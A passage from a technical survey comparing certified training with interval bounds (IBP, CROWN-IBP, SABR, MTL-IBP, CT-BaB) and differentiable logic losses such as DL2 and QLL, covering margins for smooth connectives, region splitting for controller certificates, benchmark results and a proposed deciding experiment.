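| Minimum of signed values with linear bounds | −0.1 | yes |
| DL2 with separate bounds on each half | 0 | yes |

When the specification is an "or", α,β-CROWN accepts a piece of the region once it proves any one alternative for that whole piece. It therefore relies on splitting when it can't prove any single alternative over the whole region.

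### The margin for smooth connectives

QLL's smooth "or" of n alternatives can understate the violation by up to (log n)/p, because the sum of exponentials inside its logarithm can be up to n times its largest term. A proof therefore needs an upper bound of −(log n)/p or lower. At p = 5, the bound must be at most −0.14 for two alternatives and −0.28 for the four turning advisories. Reducing the margin for four alternatives to 0.01 would require a p of about 139. The "or" would then be almost the same as the minimum and give nearly all of the slope to one alternative unless the values are very close.

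QLL's "and" errs only on the safe side, so it can miss a valid proof but cannot produce a false one. Local robustness with ten classes has nine comparisons, so the error can be as large as 0.44 at p = 5. If the separate bounds show that every comparison holds by exactly 0.4, they prove the property, but the smooth value is +0.04, which does not prove it.

In a formula such as "(A or B) and (C or D)", the errors in "and" and "or" don't add up. The "and" can only raise the value, so a bound of −(log 2)/p or lower still proves the whole formula. The stricter dice property in the 2026 study by Flinkow and colleagues has this form. If an "or" contains an "and" that itself contains "or"s, the margins of the nested "or"s add to that of the outer one.

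The simplest remedy is to train with the smooth connectives but check the result with the exact minimum and maximum, which needs no margin. Capucci and colleagues suggest the same approach, and their theorem about degrees of satisfaction covers both kinds of connectives. The theorem applies to one input at a time, so the sound bounds are needed to extend the result to the region.

### Splitting the region during training

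Researchers have already trained controllers on bounds for formulas with several parts. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, trained a controller together with a Lyapunov function V, using the stability condition from the previous section. Each state x in a box must either have V(x) at least ρ, which puts it outside the guarantee, or lead to a next state that is still in the box and lowers V by at least a fraction κ. Their method, CT-BaB, measures the violation by

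g(x) = min{ ρ − V(x), s(x) },

where s(x) adds up the clipped violations of the requirements on the next state. The "or" is thus a minimum, and the "and" is a sum like DL2's. If ρ = 1, V(x) = 0.5 and V at the next step is 0.2 too high, g is 0.2. If V(x) = 1.3, g is at most −0.3 whatever the controller does. The property holds if g is never positive in the box, and auto_LiRPA computes an upper bound on g as a whole.

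The box contains every state of interest, so a single bound over it would be extremely loose. CT-BaB starts with a grid of 12,480 to 58,080 smaller boxes, depending on the system. On each pass, it halves every box whose upper bound is still positive, trying a cut along each input and keeping the one with the lowest combined loss. Unlike a uniform grid, this concentrates the work on difficult parts of the region, which are not known in advance.

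Like any implication, the formula holds wherever its premise is false, so training can satisfy it by making V at least ρ almost everywhere. The guarantee would then cover almost no states. To counter this, CT-BaB adds a loss that penalises high values of V on states drawn at random from the box if too few of them have V below ρ. The designer chooses the share of states that should fall below ρ and so be covered by the guarantee.

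Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, applied bounds and splitting to systems with random disturbances. They wanted such a system to reach a goal before it entered any unsafe state. They trained a certificate, a function V that must meet four conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 at every starting state.
- V is at least β at every unsafe state.
- Outside the goal and the unsafe set, V's expected rate of change is negative.

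If a non-negative quantity starts at 1 or below and falls on average, the probability that it ever reaches β is at most 1/β. The system therefore reaches its goal safely with probability at least 1 − 1/β. A 95% guarantee requires β = 20.

The four conditions are joined by "and", and each applies to a fixed set of states. Kong and colleagues divided the state space into cells and checked each condition only in the cells that touch its set, so they didn't need an "or". The rate of change depends on V's first and second derivatives. The researchers wrote this calculation as a larger network with the same weights and passed intervals through it. The loss adds up the clipped violations, computed from the bounds, over all cells.

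If this loss reaches zero, V is a valid certificate and no separate verifier is needed. Kong and colleagues also proved that, conversely, if a certificate meets all the conditions with some margin and the bounds become exact as the cells shrink, the loss approaches zero as the partition gets finer. Neither theorem guarantees that gradient descent will find such a certificate.

The method limits the number of cells by splitting only those with the largest violations and merging neighbouring cells that satisfy a condition by a wide margin. It trains until the loss is zero or it reaches its computing limit. CT-BaB can stop earlier, with up to 6% of its boxes still unproved, and leaves α,β-CROWN to verify them.

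### Results for controllers

Shi and colleagues compared CT-BaB with an earlier method that trained on individual counterexamples, much as a logic loss does. The table gives the time α,β-CROWN needed for the proof and the size of the guaranteed region as a share of CT-BaB's box, calculated from the published volumes. With output feedback, the controller receives only some measurements and must estimate the rest of the state, so the verifier must handle more inputs.

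| System | Inputs | Trained on counterexamples | CT-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum, large torque | 2 | 33 s, 42% | 1.8 s, 88% |
| Inverted pendulum, output feedback | 4 | 94 s, 27% | 5.3 s, 52% |
| Flat model of a quadrotor drone | 6 | 1.1 h, 0.06% | 49 s, 1.0% |
| The same drone, output feedback | 8 | 8.9 h, 0.0007% | 0.8 h, 0.1% |

CT-BaB had larger guaranteed regions and faster proofs than this method on every system where the two were compared. The percentages for the drones are small partly because of the number of dimensions. In eight dimensions, a box 43% as wide as the original in every direction has only 0.1% of its volume.

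Training on bounds made the networks easier to verify, and α,β-CROWN could start from the pieces that training had already produced. Both helped shorten the proofs. For the six-input drone, the proof took 144 seconds without those pieces, so the new training accounts for most of the gain. For the eight-input drone, the verifier did not finish within 12 hours without the pieces, but this task was harder than the earlier method's proof because the region was 164 times as large. In their 2026 tutorial, Li and colleagues give a much smaller speed-up for the drone, a factor of five.

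Training itself took between 1.7 minutes and two hours, often longer than with the earlier method. CT-BaB still needed the least total time for the largest system.

Kong and colleagues trained controllers and certificates together for four systems and obtained a 95% guarantee for each. The most complex system was a model of the XV-15, a tilt-rotor aircraft that must change from near-hover to forward flight. The model has only three state variables, yet training took almost 23 hours and used 167,411 cells. In simulations, all four systems always reached their goal safely.

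ART (abstraction refinement-guided training; Xuankang Lin et al., 2020) also trains on bounds and splits the input region. It accepts specifications made of linear comparisons, including the "or" formulas of ACAS Xu. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021), which proposes a competing method, reports ART's results on all 45 collision-avoidance networks. After ordinary training, 36 of them violated at least one safety property. ART made all 36 safe, with a mean accuracy of 94.4%, and kept the other nine safe, with a mean of 94.3%.

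The paper puts the loss of accuracy at nearly six percentage points. This implies that the original networks scored about 100%, probably because their own outputs were used as the correct answers. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) also compares repaired networks with the originals, because the training data aren't public. Nine of the original networks already satisfied the safety properties, so the properties can't explain their loss of accuracy. The bounds or the training procedure must have changed these networks more than necessary.

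Most of the original failures came from 34 networks that broke the rule that "clear of conflict" must not be the worst advisory for a distant, slow intruder. This rule is an "or" of four comparisons, so ART's result shows that training on bounds can produce proofs for such formulas over a whole box of sensor readings.

### How the number of inputs limits splitting

The systems in these experiments have at most eight inputs, and the cost rises quickly even in that range. Kong and colleagues measured the increase with geometric Brownian motion, a random process that they could extend to more dimensions without changing its structure:

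| Dimensions | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |

An earlier method, which checked the conditions only after training, used 92,911 cells in two dimensions and ran out of memory in three. Bounding the conditions during training therefore needed far fewer cells, but the number still grew by a factor of five to twelve with each added dimension.

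CT-BaB handled systems with more inputs, but these required far more pieces to verify. During the final check, α,β-CROWN processed 12 pieces for the two-input pendulum with large torque, 154 million for the six-input drone and 2.7 billion for the eight-input drone. Shi and colleagues list the restriction to low-dimensional systems as a limitation and think that too many dimensions may make a proof impossible in practice.

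For larger systems, Kong and colleagues replaced the cells with random samples. They first trained V as usual, then adjusted only its last layer so that all the conditions held at every sampled state. With a million samples in ten dimensions, this took 94 seconds. With confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹, the conditions then hold except on a set with probability at most 0.00013 under the sampling distribution. But V is a valid certificate only if the conditions also hold on that remaining set, which sampling can't prove.

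Images have too many inputs for this kind of splitting. Halving the range of every input produces 32 pieces for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, but about 10²³⁶ for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. Splitting one input at a time produces fewer pieces, but each split barely tightens the bounds for an image. If all the inputs contribute equally to a hidden unit, halving one range narrows the unit's interval by 10% with five inputs, but by only 0.06% with 784. Singh and colleagues therefore consider input splitting infeasible for reducing over-regularisation in high-dimensional balls.

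The relevant dimension is that of the region, which can be much smaller than the number of pixels. For example, the rotations of a photograph by up to a given angle depend on one number. Singh and colleagues describe a method that trains on such regions by dividing the range of angles into small intervals. Covering every interval in each update would take computation proportional to their number, so each update samples just one. The method achieved the best certified results for geometric changes on several image collections, including one for self-driving cars.

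For ε-balls around images, there are two ways to avoid splitting the pixels. One is to split on whether a hidden ReLU is active or inactive. Verifiers can do this, and Shi and colleagues suggest that future training methods could also divide the problem at internal units. The other is to bound each alternative of an "or" separately, which can prove the rule without any splitting if a single alternative holds throughout the ball and the bounds on the network are tight enough. For example, the traffic-sign rule requires a group's probability to be at most 2% or at least 98%, and a small change to a picture of a speed limit sign should not move the network from one alternative to the other.

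## Does a loss at concrete inputs add anything to certified training?

If a network already trains on sound bounds for a property, adding a clipped logic loss such as DL2's for the same property has no effect on regions where the bounds prove the property with some margin. The property holds at every input in such a region, so the loss is zero at any input the search tries. The loss also stays zero after any small change to the weights, so its gradient is zero and the search wastes computation.

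| State of the region | Loss from bounds | Clipped logic loss |
|---|---|---|
| The bounds prove the property | zero | zero |
| The property holds, but the bounds are too loose to prove it | positive | zero |
| The property fails | positive | positive if the search finds a violation |

Adding the logic loss to the certified loss therefore changes the weight update only where the property fails and the search finds a violation. The certified loss already penalises the network there, although its bounds don't identify a specific input that violates the property.

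This argument applies only partly to signed losses and cross-entropy, because they still have a slope after the property holds. If the true class of a two-class network leads by 2 at the attacked input, the DL2 loss and its slope are both zero, while the cross-entropy loss is 0.13 and its slope is 0.12. With Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL), such a slope helps the search find nearby violations. But there are no violations in a region where the bounds have already proved the property, so the loss can only widen the margin there. A wider margin might help on new images, or it might only reduce accuracy.

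A logic loss can also encode a different property from the one the bounds cover, but the two may overlap. The Fashion-MNIST rule about clothes and shoes follows from local robustness on the same ball, so wherever the bounds prove robustness, a DL2 loss for the rule is zero. How much the loss can add depends on how many images the bounds leave uncertified. For the best IBP networks, this is about 6% of test images on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and about 65% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. A weaker rule, such as never confusing an animal with a vehicle, might be provable for some of those CIFAR-10 images.

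### Mixing an attack with bounds

Researchers have tested the combination of attacks and bounds extensively for local robustness. Two of the leading methods are SABR and MTL-IBP.

SABR, which Müller and colleagues introduced in 2023, runs IBP on a small part of the ε-ball:

1. An attack searches the ball for an input with a high loss.
2. SABR places a small box of radius λε around that input, with λ between 0 and 1. If the box would stick out of the ball, SABR moves it inwards.
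3. IBP computes the certified loss for the small box.

For example, if a pixel has the value 0.5, ε and λ are both 0.1, and the attack raises the pixel to 0.6, the small box runs from 0.58 to 0.60. At λ = 0 the result is the loss at the attacked input, and at λ = 1 it is the ordinary IBP loss.

MTL-IBP runs IBP on the whole ball but gives the result less weight:

α × (certified loss) + (1 − α) × (loss at the attacked input)

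De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*. They call a family of losses expressive if a single parameter can move it continuously from the attack-based loss to the certified loss, and argue that this flexibility matters more than the exact formula.

The two small networks from the discussion of zero losses show how the mixtures behave. Both have one input between −1 and 2, and the property requires an output of at most 1.5. The network f satisfies it, while g violates it near x = 2. The published methods use cross-entropy, but DL2 makes the arithmetic easier. With λ and α both at 0.1, the losses are:

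| Network and point found | Attack only | IBP | SABR | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g, search reaches x = 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.70 |
| g, search stays at x = 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| f, search stays at x = 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.15 |

IBP gives f more than half the loss it gives g, although f satisfies the property. If the search finds the violation in g, both mixtures separate the networks much better. SABR gives f a loss of zero, because IBP's upper bound on the small box is only 1.3. But if the search fails, SABR gives g a loss of zero too. An MTL-IBP loss of zero would still prove the property for any α above zero, because neither part can be negative, so the certified part must be zero.

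### What the mixtures gain

Kaulen and colleagues included both methods in their 2026 search and gave them the same number of trials as IBP and CROWN-IBP. For each method, the table shows the network with the highest certified accuracy among those the study compares with earlier results. It lists clean accuracy first and certified accuracy second.

| Data set, ε | IBP | CROWN-IBP | SABR | MTL-IBP |
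|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.5% / 94.0% | 97.9% / 93.3% | 98.8% / 93.6% | 98.7% / 93.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 69.2% / 56.0% | 76.3% / 60.9% | 80.2% / 64.4% | 79.9% / 64.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 51.0% / 35.4% | 52.5% / 34.4% | 54.9% / 35.0% | 54.2% / 35.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 32.1% / 21.6% | 30.8% / 22.2% | 40.6% / 28.9% | 39.8% / 30.7% |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP beats CROWN-IBP by about 3.5 points in both clean and certified accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, it leads by almost nine points in clean accuracy and more than eight in certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it gains about three points of clean accuracy over IBP at the same certified accuracy. On MNIST, any gain is within the noise.

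MTL-IBP gives the bounds less weight than IBP does and also trains on attacked inputs. The study partly separates these two effects because it also tuned κ, the weight of the loss on unaltered images, for IBP. Even with this tuning, IBP's certified accuracy at 2/255 was 8.5 points lower than MTL-IBP's, and its clean accuracy was nearly 11 points lower. Attacked inputs therefore seem to provide a benefit that unaltered images don't. The control is imperfect because the tuning for MTL-IBP also covered the number and size of the attack steps and the attack radius.

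The gain depends on a strong verifier. Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks with published settings for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and checked them with CROWN's bounds alone, which certified 53.2% of the images for IBP, 50.1% for MTL-IBP and 46.3% for SABR. The original MTL-IBP and SABR networks reached about 63% only under verifiers that can split the problem into cases. Such checks are slow. In the 2026 study, verifying the networks on the 2/255 fronts took 1,311 hours for MTL-IBP and 1,585 for SABR. Cutting the time limit per image from 1,000 to 100 seconds reduced this to 208 and 227 hours without changing the fronts.

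De Palma and colleagues varied the mixing parameter in SABR, MTL-IBP and CC-IBP and found that closer approximations of the worst loss did not necessarily give better networks, so a better estimate of that loss doesn't explain the gain. In most of their experiments with the methods they proposed, the attack took only one step. Improving the search used in a logic loss therefore might not improve a mixture that contains it.

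Training on attacked inputs may be less necessary at large radii, even for resisting attacks. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) compared training on bounds with training on ten-step PGD attacks on CIFAR-10. With shallower networks and longer training, plain IBP produced networks that withstood attacks better at large radii than PGD training did. Training on attacks with more steps also left networks with a lower IBP loss, so training at concrete inputs can tighten the bounds somewhat without computing them.

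These results support adding a loss at concrete inputs when ε is small, but they don't test differentiable logics. The loss at the attacked input was cross-entropy, and the bounds covered the same property. For local robustness, QLL with p = 1 reduces to cross-entropy, so MTL-IBP is already a mixture of QLL and IBP for that formula. It remains open whether the result carries over to formulas with an "or" or an implication.

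### Closer comparisons

Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would train the same network on the same property once with a differentiable logic, once with IBP or CROWN-IBP, and once with both. Shi and colleagues' comparison of controllers comes close, but the rival method trained on individual counterexamples and did not use a general differentiable logic.

Another comparison concerns programs that combine a neural network with ordinary code. In an example from *Safe Neurosymbolic Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Execution* (Yang and Chaudhuri, 2022), a network receives x, between −5 and 5, and outputs y. If y is at most 1, the program sets z to x + 10; otherwise, it sets z to x − 5. The property requires z to be at most 1, so only the second branch is safe.

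Suppose the bounds show that y lies between −2 and 2. The program can then take either branch, and z lies between 5 and 15 in the first and between −10 and 0 in the second. These limits depend on x but not on the network's weights. A small change to the weights therefore does not change the bounds on z, so a training loss computed from them has zero gradient with respect to the weights.

Differentiable symbolic execution (DSE) instead samples branches, choosing each with a probability equal to its share of the interval for y. The unsafe branch's share is 75%, but it falls to 50% if training raises the lower limit of y from −2 to 0. The expected loss falls too, so gradient descent can steer the program away from the unsafe branch.

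Yang and Chaudhuri compared DSE with DiffAI+, their extension of the 2018 certified training system by Mirman and colleagues. They tested both on five small program patterns, each with three network sizes. They used a sound analysis to measure the share of the program's symbolic paths, each covering a whole set of inputs, that were provably safe. The share was zero in 11 of the 15 cases with DiffAI+ and between 70% and 100% in all 15 with DSE. In four control tasks, the share reached about 80% with DSE after training on only 200 examples. DiffAI+ failed to produce safe programs for three of these tasks and needed thousands of examples for the fourth. DSE's prediction error was sometimes higher.

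Sampling can therefore help where bounds give no useful gradient, which is a different benefit from the one in SABR and MTL-IBP. But DSE samples program paths rather than single inputs and computes interval bounds along each path, so the experiment compares two ways of using bounds. DSE can also miss an unsafe path with very low probability, a weakness it shares with attack-based losses.

*Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues, 2020) has the reverse gap, since it uses a logic loss and formal proofs but no certified training. Its goal is for similar people to receive the same decision. One of its rules counts two people as similar if they differ only in race and by small amounts in numerical attributes such as income.

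The system has an encoder, which turns each person's data into a list of 20 numbers, and a classifier, which makes a decision from that list. A DL2 loss trains the encoder to give similar people nearly the same list, using pairs found by searching for the largest violations. The classifier trains on lists altered slightly to try to change its decision, so that it learns to ignore small differences. After training, an exact solver computes how far apart the lists of similar people can be, then checks that the decision stays the same throughout a box of that size around a person's list.

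Ruoss and colleagues tested 22 combinations of data set and fairness rule. Compared with training without the fairness loss, the share of people with a certificate rose in every case, and it exceeded 95% in 12 of them. Three examples show the range:

| Data set and rule | Accuracy, without → with fairness loss | Certified, without → with fairness loss |
|---|---|---|
| Health, categories and numbers may vary | 80.7% → 80.7% | 24.7% → 97.3% |
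| German credit, same rule | 76.0% → 70.0% | 68.0% → 95.5% |
| Law School, same rule | 84.4% → 84.5% | 11.6% → 28.9% |

Accuracy fell most for German credit, by six points. In the other 21 cases, it fell by at most three points, and in some it rose. A certificate means only that all similar people get the same decision, not that the decision is correct.

These rates are far higher than DL2's on images, where Marabou proved local robustness for about 10% of MNIST images at ε = 0.2. The encoders had either no hidden layer or one with 20 units, and the solver took 0.02 to 1.23 seconds per person on average. A logic loss can thus lead to many proofs when the network is small enough to check exactly.

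The study could have used IBP as a baseline. The data represent race as a list of entries, with one 1 and the rest 0s. Letting every entry range from 0 to 1 would give a box that contains every possible race, but also mixtures that match no real person, so the bounds would be sound but looser than necessary. Without that baseline, the study shows that DL2 beats training without a fairness loss, but not that it adds anything to training with bounds.

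### Comparing results across papers

For local robustness, verified satisfaction and certified accuracy are the same measure, which makes results from separate papers comparable.

| | QLL, p = 5 (2026) | IBP (2018) | IBP (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Clean accuracy, ordinary training | 97.6% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| Clean accuracy, this method | 96.1% | 98.3% | 98.5% |
| Certified accuracy | 46.0% | 95.5% | 94.0% |
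| Network | small convolutional | five convolutional layers | CNN7 |
| Verifier's limit per image | 30 seconds | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Images checked | random subset | test set | test set |

The third column understates IBP's lead. A ball of radius 0.3 contains the ball of radius 0.2 around the same image, so the IBP network would also certify at least 94.0% of the images at ε = 0.2. The gap is much smaller at ε = 0.1, with 88.2% for QLL and 97.8% for the 2018 IBP network.

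The verifier's time limit, the small sample and the variation between seeds cannot explain the gap at ε = 0.2. An attack on the whole test set found violations for all but about 68% of the images for QLL, so a verifier could certify at most that share, even with unlimited time. QLL's certified accuracy had a standard deviation of 23 points across seeds, but the share of images that withstood the attack varied by only about four points.

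Network size, tuning and the training radius could matter more. A larger network might have resisted attacks better with the QLL loss. The 2026 IBP network also came from an extensive search that could set the training radius above the test radius, whereas Flinkow and colleagues did not tune the training for QLL and trained at the test radius. The comparison makes it likely that training with bounds is better than training with a logic loss alone for this property, but it doesn't show how much of the 50-point gap comes from the loss. It also doesn't test using both together.

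Drops in accuracy are harder to compare because the networks started from different levels. QLL lost 1.5 points relative to ordinary training of the same network at ε = 0.2, and the 2018 IBP network lost 1.1. So on MNIST, IBP's much higher certified accuracy did not come with a visibly larger drop in accuracy.

Certified training loses the most accuracy on CIFAR-10, where a logic loss might lose less. However, the logic-loss networks that Flinkow and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 were tested only with attacks, and their rules concerned the order of class probabilities. The best available evidence on lost accuracy therefore comes from the mixtures. Compared with ordinary training of CNN7, the networks in the earlier table lost 22 points at 2/255 with IBP, 15 with CROWN-IBP and 11 with MTL-IBP. At 8/255, they lost 40 points with IBP and 37 with MTL-IBP.

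### An experiment that would decide the matter

Several developers of logic losses see certified training as the next step. Flinkow and colleagues conclude on a poster about their 2024 comparison that training with a logic loss gives some formal guarantees but not strong ones, and they list certified training as future work. When presenting their 2025 framework, they write that loss-based methods provide almost no formal guarantees and suggest integrating ideas from certified training.

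A decisive experiment would train one architecture on one property in five ways:

- with the ordinary loss alone;
- with a logic loss at attacked inputs;
- with bounds on the same logical formula;
- with a mixture of the bounds and the logic loss;
- with the same mixture, but with the ordinary prediction loss at the attacked input in place of the logic loss.

If the fourth network beats the third, a loss at concrete inputs adds something to the bounds. If it also beats the fifth, the logic contributes more than the attack alone. All five networks should have the same verifier, time limit and tuning budget, with settings chosen on separate validation images. Because each mixture trades clean accuracy for proofs, the experiment should compare whole Pareto fronts, as Kaulen and colleagues did. They found that 50 trials per search often gave a good approximation, so the computation would be manageable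 with small networks.

Local robustness would be a poor choice of property, because the last two networks would be identical for QLL with p = 1. The rule about clothes and shoes avoids this problem, but QLL alone already reached 97.4% at ε = 0.1, so a larger radius would leave more room for improvement.

Formulas with "or" would be the most informative test, because bounding the alternatives separately can cause false alarms. In the earlier example with y = x, the bound on the DL2 loss was 0.81 although the property always held. An MTL-IBP-style mixture with α = 0.1 would reduce this false penalty to 0.081. Splitting the region would remove it. For properties with few inputs, the experiment should therefore include splitting as another comparison.

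The number of training runs matters too. QLL at ε = 0.2 had a standard deviation of 23 points, so the average of five runs has a standard error of about 10 points. If two methods both varied that much, detecting a 10-point difference with 80% probability would take about 85 runs of each. Networks trained on bounds vary far less. Kaulen and colleagues found a standard deviation of at most half a point over three seeds, so a few runs might be enough to compare training on the mixtures with training on the bounds alone.
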